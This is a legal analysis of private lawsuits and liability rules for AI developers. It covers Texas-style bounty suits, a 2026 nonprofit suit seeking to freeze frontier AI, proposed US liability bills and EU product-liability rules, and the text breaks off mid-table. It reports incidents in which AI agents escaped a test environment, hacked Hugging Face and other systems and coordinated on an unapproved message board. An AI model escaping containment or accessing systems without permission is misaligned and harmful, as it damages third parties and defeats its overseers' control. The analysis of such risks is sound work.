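Texas's SB 8, in force since September 2021, bars officials from enforcing it, whereas Proposition 65 gives them the first chance to sue. SB 8 forbids abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks of pregnancy. Any private person can sue whoever performs such an abortion or "aids or abets" one, for instance by paying for it. The plaintiff need not live in Texas or know the patient. A plaintiff who wins gets at least $10,000 per abortion plus legal fees, but a defendant who wins cannot recover legal fees.

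To prevent a challenge, the Texas legislature barred officials from enforcing SB 8. In 2021, *Roe v. Wade* still protected abortion at six weeks, but clinics had no enforcing official to sue before the law took effect. They sued a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general and several licensing officials, among others. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the clinics could not sue the judge, the clerk or the attorney general. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that judges decide disputes and clerks process them, so neither are the clinics' opponents. Eight justices let the case against the licensing officials continue. The Texas Supreme Court then ended the challenge by holding that those officials had no power to enforce the law either.

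A clinic could still raise the Constitution as a defense after somebody sued it. But a clinic that performed 100 forbidden abortions a month would risk at least $1 million a month on that defense, and most clinics stopped performing them. Abortions in Texas fell by about half in the first month, though hardly anyone had sued. One doctor, Alan Braid, announced that he had broken the law to test it. A Chicago man with no connection to the patient sued him, and in 2022 a Texas judge dismissed the case because the state's own constitution required the plaintiff to have been injured.

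California copied the Texas design for guns in SB 1327, signed in July 2022. It lets private people claim at least $10,000 for each illegal assault weapon or untraceable "ghost gun" that someone makes or sells, and it lapses if courts strike down the Texas law. Governor Newsom presented it as a reply to the Supreme Court's decision. A federal judge blocked a companion rule, also modeled on Texas law, that could have made people who challenged gun laws pay the government's legal fees. Texas used private suits again in a 2025 law on abortion pills. The minimum award is $100,000, but an unrelated plaintiff keeps only a tenth and the rest goes to charity.

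No AI law has copied the whole design, and neither have the best-known AI bills. Oregon's chatbot law copies part of it by leaving enforcement entirely to private plaintiffs, but they must have an injury. Relying only on private suits can be powerful by itself. Utah lets people sue pornography sites that fail to check visitors' ages and gives no official the job of enforcing the rule. A federal appeals court held in *Free Speech Coalition v. Anderson* (2024) that the industry could not challenge the law by suing the attorney general. Pornhub had blocked visitors from Utah before the ruling.

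A state that added the bounty could deter developers far more. If any resident could claim $10,000 for each download of an open-weight model without approved safeguards, 100,000 downloads would expose the developer to $1 billion in liability. The developer would probably withdraw the model before a court could decide whether the law was valid. Bounties are a poor way to regulate products that generate speech, because an unconstitutional rule would deter developers almost as much as a constitutional one.

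### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

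Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest of its introduction relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

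These warnings are unusually useful evidence because a defendant cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But a court will normally treat a statement as an admission only by the company that made it, so Amodei's estimate does not bind Google. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world," which he made before OpenAI existed.

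The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely mainly on "unlawful" and "unfair". A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, including one that gives private people no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a corporation sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the ban on those sales was a criminal law and the corporation was not a victim.

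According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

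Only the fourth resembles an ordinary crime, but hacking laws generally require a person who knowingly breaks in. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the nonprofits would still have to prove the knowledge that a criminal statute requires. That may be why they also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or property of many people. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed her in some special way. The companies will say that the nonprofits are using the Unfair Competition Law to avoid that rule.

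"Unfair" covers practices that no other law forbids. California courts have not settled on a test for it outside disputes between competitors. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require that it violate a policy in a specific law. The first test should suit the nonprofits better, because they could argue that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the next model's benefits. Under the second, they would need to find a law whose policy is to prevent uncontrolled AI. The companies would answer that SB 53 pursues that policy through published plans and incident reports and does not restrict development.

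### How an advocacy group can lose money

*Stop Youth Addiction* would be decided differently today. Under Proposition 64, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. Voters passed the measure in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to demand settlements from hundreds of small auto repair shops and restaurants over minor violations. None of the four nonprofits says that an AI agent hacked it, but they say they had to move resources away from other planned work to deal with the threat, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

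In California, staff time spent responding to a defendant's conduct can be enough to give an organization standing to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the insurer Aetna's policy discouraged doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and trying to change the policy. The California Supreme Court held that this salaried time counted as lost money, provided that the association was responding to a threat to its mission and did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit. The federal rule is stricter, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

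Irreplaceable probably has a better argument than the Alliance for Secure AI. An education group that cancels a $50,000 project so that it can help schools respond to AI agents has lost the use of that money for its ordinary work, whereas campaigning about AI risk is the ordinary work of a group founded to do it. The companies will also ask which spending each of them caused, since a group that reacted to OpenAI's July incident has not necessarily lost anything because of Meta. *Aetna* makes the injury rule fairly easy for an established organization to meet, which leaves the Unfair Competition Law closer to a citizen-suit law than the voters of 2004 probably intended.

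The injunction is the nonprofits' main remedy because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages or penalties under the law. They can get back money the defendant took from them, but the nonprofits' losses were mostly staff time, not money paid to the AI companies. If they win an order that benefits the public, a separate statute may let them recover their lawyers' fees.

The attorney general has more legal options. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims against OpenAI over the July incident under the same law and nuisance law, neither of which requires the state to show that it lost money. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. This case is much easier to try because it concerns one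 company's conduct in one attack that lasted about two and a half days.

### Harm that has not happened

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the nuisance theory covers both past incidents and future harm. The past incidents justify an order against similar conduct, such as testing hacking agents on a network that can reach the internet, but they are a much weaker justification for a ban on all stronger models. To justify that ban, the nonprofits need to rely on the threat of a future catastrophe, and lawyers were doubtful about such a claim in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

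Courts have rejected suits meant to prevent the end of the world before. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost, and an appeals court later called the fear speculative. The physicists who ran the collider had studied the danger and said there was none, whereas the AI companies' executives say the danger from their technology is real.

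Judges sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and release it. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because the danger was highly probable. Justice Ryan, concurring, thought courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His view favors the nonprofits, but a California judge does not have to follow it.

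Even on that view, the judge would have to weigh the lives the order saves against the medicines and other benefits it delays. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the companies continue, *q* the chance if the court stops them, and *L* the number of lives at stake. The order then saves (*p* − *q*) × *L* lives a year on average. If *p* is 1 percent, *q* is 0.4 percent and *L* is 10 million, it saves 60,000 lives a year. If developers outside the court's reach mostly take the defendants' place and *q* is 0.95 percent, it saves 5,000. The executives' warnings are evidence only about *p*, so the nonprofits will need separate evidence that stopping five companies would make the world much safer.

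Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the complaint too readily assumes that a company cannot control models it does not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The comparison is limited, however, because AI models, unlike aspirin, can act in ways that evade testing.

### Whether a judge can stop an industry

California courts can decline an Unfair Competition Law claim that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies will argue that frontier AI is the clearest example of such a case, and that the legislature has already set policy for it in SB 53. The nonprofits have a decent answer to the second argument. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that a law protects a practice from an unfairness claim only if it actually permits the practice or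 bars the claim. SB 53 does not authorize developers to build any model they want, and it preserves other remedies.

The plaintiffs answer the first point by arguing that nobody else is doing the job. Their complaint says that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products." OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks in September, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or sanction. This is a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for regulation by a judge, who would hear from the lawyers in one case and could not hire a staff of engineers or revise the rule every few months.

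The order would also be hard to word, because a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and so has to know what it forbids. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at writing code, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable." The order might also forbid a model that resists jailbreaks better because it understands requests better. If the order limited each company to the capability of its own best system, Meta could not build a model as strong as one that a competitor already sells.

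State officials have asked for conditions instead of a freeze. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes Florida's request to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, and Claims Journal reports that the judge has not yet ruled on it. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A court could appoint an expert to check whether outside testers had approved a model, but there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.

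Older pollution cases also support imposing conditions rather than ordering a halt. In 1974 a federal judge ordered Reserve Mining to immediately stop dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which closed its plant. Within days, the Eighth Circuit let the plant reopen. It later agreed that the fibers were a potential threat to health but gave the company time to switch to disposal on land, because the danger was uncertain and closing the plant would have eliminated thousands of jobs. A judge in an AI case who followed that example might let training continue but require the companies to build secure test environments by a fixed date.

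After Florida's request, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The nonprofits can cite this to show that a company can survive a pause. OpenAI can reply that a court order is unnecessary because it has already paused. Courts are wary of that argument because a defendant can start again once the case ends.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow down together. A company that slows down because a judge orders it to has not conspired with its rivals. But if the five companies settled with the nonprofits by promising to slow down, the antitrust plaintiffs could call the settlement another illegal agreement.

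### The speech defense to an injunction

The companies can also argue that the order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never allow. A ban on deploying a better chatbot would keep its answers from the public, including answers about politics or medicine that are unrelated to hacking. Users' right to receive speech, which helped the chatbot company in *Garcia*, would also support this argument.

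The nonprofits can respond by citing *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and the Second Circuit upheld an order to take it down. The court agreed that computer code is speech but gave the state more room to restrict what a program does than what it expresses. A rule against letting an AI agent break into a database restricts what the agent does and has little to do with anyone's opinions.

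That answer works better for the order on autonomous research than for the general freeze. A system that designs and trains its successor without human direction is mostly acting rather than speaking, and the ban would leave people free to publish their own research. The freeze on "more capable" systems, however, would cover even a system that was only better at translating poetry. Even if the judge treated the freeze as a rule about what software does, the nonprofits would have to explain why preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons required stopping so much harmless speech. An order requiring secure containment for experimental hacking agents would avoid most of that problem.

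## Bills in Congress on who may sue an AI developer

Four nonprofits are asking a California judge to halt frontier AI, and members of Congress are proposing to make its developers pay for the harm it does. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when agents running on advanced models that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later found more than 1,200 agents using an unapproved message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic's models had got into outside systems without permission in four cases, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

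The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent goes wrong (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

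In March, the White House also proposed an obstacle to such lawsuits. Its legislative framework, covered in Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), urged Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalizing" includes awarding damages, the families in Tumbler Ridge could lose the state-law claims they depend on.

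### What the federal hacking law offers a victim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal statute, but it lets people and companies sue a hacker for compensation and an injunction. Most plaintiffs must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which a company investigating a serious break-in will easily spend. Intent is harder to show, because the main offenses require someone to intentionally access a computer or knowingly send harmful code. PYMNTS (2026) reports that courts have begun to decide who "accesses" a computer when an agent does so for a user, a question the Ninth Circuit addressed in August. In those cases a user gave the agent a task, but no customer sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The act also bars suits over negligently designed software, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer for building an agent carelessly.

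Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." His warning is fair for statutes that require intent, but too broad for tort law. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless in containing its agents, and California's AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted autonomously. Hugging Face would also avoid the main difficulty in cases of third-party misuse, because no outside criminal came between OpenAI's conduct and the harm.

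### Four proposals to make developers pay

Four proposals would give victims new grounds to sue. Neither chamber has passed any of them. The Senate did approve a separate deepfake bill, the DEFIANCE Act, in January.

| Proposal | Whom it would make liable | Basis of liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers and some deployers | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Introduced September 2025 |
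| Blackburn draft | Developers and deployers | Failure to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm to others, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed of these bills. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) that parents should be able to sue an AI company just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car. The bill would treat AI systems as products. Whether they are products is a question courts now have to decide case by case. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2025), would let individuals, classes of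 individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue in federal court. It does not list companies, so Hugging Face apparently could not sue under it, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business."

A plaintiff could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

- it did not take reasonable care in designing the system
- it did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
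- the system did not live up to an express promise
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner"

On the first claim, the plaintiff must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. On the fourth, the developer can be liable even if it took all possible care. A developer can defend against a claim about warnings by showing that the danger was obvious, though the bill presumes that the danger was not obvious to a minor.

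The bill covers a broad range of harms, including financial and reputational injury, whereas ordinary product law seldom compensates a purely financial loss. A winning plaintiff could also recover legal fees, but not statutory damages. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would help X users whose contracts require them to sue in Texas courts. However, the bill leaves Section 230's immunity in place.

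The bill would cover any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. A victim who has not yet sued could therefore use the bill, but it would not apply to the Tumbler Ridge suits already in court.

Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith writing on a blog for defense lawyers, objects that breaking a safety law would automatically make a product defective, while obeying one would not rule out a defect. Lanphear also thinks it will be hard to say which AI failures "ordinarily" result from a defect, a condition for inferring a defect from circumstantial evidence. But both rules come almost word for word from the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law, so neither is radical. The definition of AI is more open to objection, because it includes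 software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" to help people make decisions. A tax calculator or a complex spreadsheet might qualify, and its maker would face strict liability under a law meant for chatbots.

The bill has had no recorded vote, though PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* shows that three more senators signed on in March 2026. One was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who had just released a much longer draft of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her draft would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Her earlier outline let both private plaintiffs and attorneys general sue on the AI LEAD Act's four grounds. Blackburn would also end Section 230, PYMNTS reports. Ending it would remove the biggest obstacle to suing for many deepfake victims,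 but would also expose every small forum to suits over its users' posts.

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is much narrower. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That would cover cases that current hacking law misses because it requires intent. A developer could presumably defend itself by showing that its limits were reasonable, so a case would probably depend on what tests it ran and how it responded to the results. For Hugging Face, the most important detail is whether it could sue on its own or would have to wait for a prosecutor.

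Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer could be liable under the draft even if it took reasonable care.

### An agent that a user tells to steal

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's brokerage account. The agent finds the answers to her security questions online, resets her password and sends him $40,000. The developer runs the agent on its own servers.

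The AI LEAD Act would let the victim sue the man who used AI to steal her money, because its definition of a deployer includes someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. If he deliberately misused the system, he would be liable as though he had developed it. This would help her little, because she can already sue him for taking the money, and he may have spent it.

Her claim against the developer is more valuable. Her financial loss counts as harm, and theft is a foreseeable misuse of an agent that can move money. She could propose an alternative design that refuses to reset a password until the user proves that the account is his. The developer might answer that this check would also stop a daughter from managing her sick father's finances. If the agent already refuses 999 of every 1,000 such requests, the developer could also argue that it is not defective. Under the bill's fourth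 claim, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but the woman would still have to prove a defect.

She would also have to show that the defect was "a" proximate cause of the theft. The developer could argue that the man's crime was a superseding cause, but that argument would be weak under the fourth claim, which expressly covers foreseeable misuse.

The bill is unclear about how the two defendants would split the damages. It makes each "jointly and severally liable," which normally means that she can collect everything from either one, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." If a jury blamed the thief for 75 percent of her $40,000 loss and the developer for 25 percent, the developer might owe the full $40,000 or only $10,000. A court would have to decide which, and if the thief couldn't be traced, that decision would determine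 whether she gets most of her money back.

The CLAIM Act would help her more if it covers thefts that a user orders, not just harm an agent does on its own. The developer's refusal rate would then matter much less, because reasonable care is no defense under the act. If the act also does not require proof of a defect, she would mainly have to prove that the agent took her money. The Hawley-Murphy bill would help only if resetting her password counts as hacking. It would not cover an agent that phoned her and talked her into sending the money.

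A rule like Trahan's also gives a developer reason to do more than negligence law requires. Suppose users of one company's agent steal $40,000 from each of 1,000 people a year, and a $5 million identity check would prevent 600 of those thefts. If a jury considers that check reasonable, a developer subject only to negligence law will install it and owe nothing for the other 400 thefts, and the victims will bear the remaining $16 million. Under strict liability the developer pays that $16 million, so it has a reason to look for a better check that no jury would have known to demand. Spread over 20 million subscribers, the payment would be 80 cents each per year.

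That reasoning is weaker for a model that people can download, because its developer has no subscribers to charge and cannot check who is using it. Strict liability might lead the company to stop publishing models, which would also deprive the researchers and small firms that use them lawfully.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the grandmother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice would finally have a statute to use against the companies. Fraud is a foreseeable misuse of a voice model, and a consent check is an alternative design. A lawyer might also take a $9,000 case because of the Act's provision on legal fees.

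### Immunity for developers who publish

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in June 2025 with the RISE Act. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and its tests, publish the specification that governs the model's behavior, and tell professionals about its known weaknesses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, NBC News reports.

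If a hospital's AI overlooked a tumor, for example, the patient could sue the radiologist but usually not the developer. That is reasonable when the radiologist knew about the AI's weakness and could have checked the scan, but much less so when no competent doctor could have seen the mistake. The patient would then receive nothing, because the radiologist would have done nothing wrong and the developer would be immune.

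The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the brokerage case, because a thief is not a professional serving a client. It is therefore a much smaller threat to victims of third-party misuse than Illinois's failed SB 3444, which covered catastrophes.

### Barring state laws on model development

In June 2026, Trahan also released a discussion draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development includes training a model and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use and apply laws that do not single out AI.

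| State law or claim | Probable effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington | Private suits continue, because these laws govern products already in use |
| California's AB 621 on sexual deepfakes | Private suits continue for the same reason |
| Illinois's biometric law and California's Unfair Competition Law | Private suits continue, because these laws apply generally |
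| Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Federal rules replace the main duties, which victims could not enforce anyway |
| The employee's right to sue under California's SB 53 | A narrower federal right probably replaces it |
| Negligence and product liability suits | Continue |

Employees would lose the most. Unlike SB 53's right to sue, the federal version covers only reports of a violation of federal law, and employees would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and wait up to 180 days before suing. It would provide for double back wages and make arbitration agreements unenforceable, but it would not protect someone who warned that a legal experiment could kill thousands of people. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a serious defect, though he praises the draft's federal safety rules as the best yet proposed.

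Ordinary tort suits would survive because the draft says that nothing in its preemption section "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State." The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that this includes product liability suits. Congress had reason to be explicit because the Supreme Court has sometimes treated tort suits as a form of regulation. On that basis, a Senate Commerce Committee document argued that an earlier proposal, a 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation, would have blocked even wrongful death cases. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill.

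Even so, tort suits are not fully protected. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. Congress had expressly preserved common-law suits, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. A developer could make a similar argument if federally licensed auditors had approved its safeguards. The argument would be weaker than Honda's unless a regulator had deliberately let developers choose among safeguards. Congress could rule it out by extending the clause on common-law remedies to the whole act.

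Under the draft, for three years a state legislature could not require developers to test models for biological dangers before release, but a jury in the same state could find a developer careless for skipping the test. That strengthens Ball's objection to juries without expertise, because the legislature could not give them a standard of care to apply.

Bullock thinks the ban may reach much further than the frontier laws, because no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts have no precedent for it. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that he overlooks the word "model," which confines the ban to the development of models, not AI in general. That is a natural reading of the text, but it is harder to defend because Trahan's own office lists part of a California law on labeling AI-generated images, video and sound among the laws the draft would preempt.

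If a labeling rule can count as regulating development, a company sued under California's SB 1119 because its chatbot encouraged a child's self-harm could argue that SB 1119 does too, since the only effective measure is to retrain the model. This argument should fail because the law applies to products already in use, but a family might spend a year fighting it before the court considers the facts of the case.

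In July, Trahan, Obernolte and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. In September, Trahan was still urging the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, according to Whitford's (2026) *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

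Senate negotiators were working on a different combination that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If such a bill did not mention private suits, victims almost certainly could not sue under it, given *Sandoval* and *Saba*. If it also removed the state laws they could have used, they could end up worse off than before, with a duty of care that only the government could enforce.

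### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee is in line to lead it. She announced her own plan for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Bills that let victims sue will therefore probably get more attention, and a broad ban on state laws will be harder to pass without strong federal rules in return.

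Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and would have to be reintroduced. Durbin and Lummis are both retiring, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will each need a new lead sponsor. Hawley is staying and could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act himself. His involvement matters because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60.

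President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Bessent's praise for liability helps supporters argue for these bills, but he was defending existing laws, not asking for new ones.

The election does not affect the suits already in court or the Supreme Court's rule that federal plaintiffs need a concrete injury, and it does not delay the state laws. The chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

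## The European Union's product liability rules

Starting December 9, 2026, the European Union's member states must apply a law that lets people sue the maker of defective software without proving carelessness, much as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States. Unlike most of the American laws, the EU encourages suits by making it easier to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury. It sets no fixed sum per violation and relies less on class actions, and in most member states a losing claimant has to pay at least part of the winner's legal costs.

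The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. It expressly covers AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. Each member state must pass its own law to achieve what the directive requires.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

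In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered any loss that national law compensates, whereas product liability covers only a short list of losses. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI hiring tool discriminates against. The directive would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

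That presumption would have helped victims of third-party misuse less than it seems, because it covered only the link between the developer's fault and the AI's output. A shooting victim, for example, would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the chatbot's advice contributed to the shooting.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement." The announcement followed a summit in Paris where U.S. Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. One parliamentary committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers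 and governments tried to save it. The withdrawal still became official in October 2025.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak argument for having no directive, because without one each country applies its own fault rules to AI.

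The dispute resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had hacked several companies. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the proposal back, while the center-right's Arba Kokalari says the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate that act, responds that its fines can punish companies without compensating victims (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He is right about the fines, and those under California's frontier-model law don't compensate victims either.

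### Getting evidence and proving a defect

Suppose a man in Munich asks a chatbot how to tamper with his former wife's boiler. He follows the answer, and she suffers lasting injuries from carbon monoxide. If she sues the developer under the new rules, she has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injuries. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as its safety tests.

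Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the developer compile new documents and explain technical data in a form she can understand. Many European plaintiffs, unlike American ones, are not used to demanding documents from the other side. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

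The duty applies only to defendants. If the man had used another company's app built on the developer's model, and she sued only the app's maker, the directive would not help her get the developer's tests, so she would do better to sue both. The developer is liable if its model was a defective component that made the app defective, and she can then collect the full amount from either company. For her, this is an advantage over the American chatbot laws that cover only operators. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorized representative there.

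The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence it owes her
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must presume causation too. In complex cases, the court must also presume the defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them but shows that they are likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the model works to benefit from the rule. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

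Courts will have to decide what "likely" means. Many European countries require a high degree of probability in civil cases, while American courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, the rule mostly gives European claimants the same standard of proof as Americans. The victims in the earlier poisoning example would still lose if there was only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference.

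### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim compensation for harm caused by a defective AI product, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happened | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A user physically injures a stranger | Yes |
| The victim develops a medically certified psychological illness | Yes |
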